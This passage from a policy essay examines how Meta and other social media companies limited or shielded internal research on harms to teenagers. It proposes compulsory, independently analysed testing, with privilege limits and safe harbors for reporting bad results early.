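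So the leak did not end Meta's research, although Zuckerberg had asked whether to stop studying mental health harms (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks*). But according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, unredacted documents that later emerged from lawsuits show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. In August 2026 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If employees did this, a company can keep safety data from its leaders even while its researchers continue working.

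These companies had reason to worry about records. Lee (2026) reports that jurors in New Mexico's first trial against Meta watched a deposition in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg what the company had learned from internal research about young users' bad experiences. The jury later imposed the maximum penalty, and other companies' lawyers probably noticed.

Children's privacy law offers a closer parallel to a rule triggered by test results, because many of its duties depend on a company knowing that a user is under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that Instagram's attitude to such users was "Don't ask, don't tell" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejects the states' claims, and this was one witness's impression. But a duty that begins when a company knows something gives the company an incentive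 not to find out, whether or not Instagram acted on it.

### How to keep companies testing

The first response to this problem is to make the tests compulsory. If the law treats a missed test as a failed one, the company gains nothing by skipping it, whatever result it expects. An evaluator can choose the survey dates at random and announce them afterward, so the company can't time its releases around them.

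Compulsory testing also deals with Zuckerberg's complaint. Meta looked worse than its competitors partly because it had studied more, and that disadvantage disappears if YouTube, TikTok and Snap have to run the same survey and all the results are published together. His email is therefore evidence against relying on voluntary research, but little evidence against an industry-wide rule.

Independent analysis makes it harder to produce a convenient result. Lubin and Gilbert suggest that neither users nor the people who handle their raw data should know the question behind a test or which version each user had. The comparison would be seen only by a small research group, which would publish the results with a public summary, as researchers do after a medical trial. The raw data would stay on the company's systems to protect users' privacy. Someone would therefore have to check that the company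 hasn't altered it.

Meta's 2020 election research, which included the quitting trials, was a voluntary arrangement, and nothing obliged the company to allow another study. Meta stated in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023) that it had no power to restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, who observed the project, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission," as discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

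The 2026 settlement goes somewhat further by giving an independent auditor access to Meta's data, systems and staff. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the settlement also sets up a research foundation, and that Meta will share data with it from users who consent. That should produce useful research, but it is no substitute for a random holdout, because users who consent may differ from those who don't.

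The auditor also has no access to legally privileged material, such as confidential communications with lawyers. Zuckerberg's 2021 email had the words "privileged and confidential" in its subject line. The judge who approved the settlement raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A company that ran its harm research through its legal department could try to keep the findings from an auditor. A testing law should state that the results of a required test are never privileged, but still let the company discuss them privately with its lawyers.

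Companies also need some reward for reporting bad news early. US federal courts generally don't let people who sue a company use its later repairs as proof that the product was defective, but this protection usually doesn't cover the research that led to the repairs. Aviation offers more protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

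If the video app's company reported a bad result within 14 days, it might avoid any additional penalty and be allowed to choose the first remedy, with a rollback only if that remedy failed. It would lose this protection if it had hidden earlier results or kept the harmful version running after the deadline. The protection shouldn't cover claims by people the product had injured, because they would then lose compensation so that the company could be rewarded for reporting.

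Research beyond the required tests needs the most protection, since the company can stop doing it. For example, a small internal study that finds a possible problem with sleep shouldn't trigger a rollback by itself. The company could instead have to report the finding to the evaluator, who would add a question about sleep to the next survey. If the finding turned out to be a false alarm, the company would have lost very little by doing the study.
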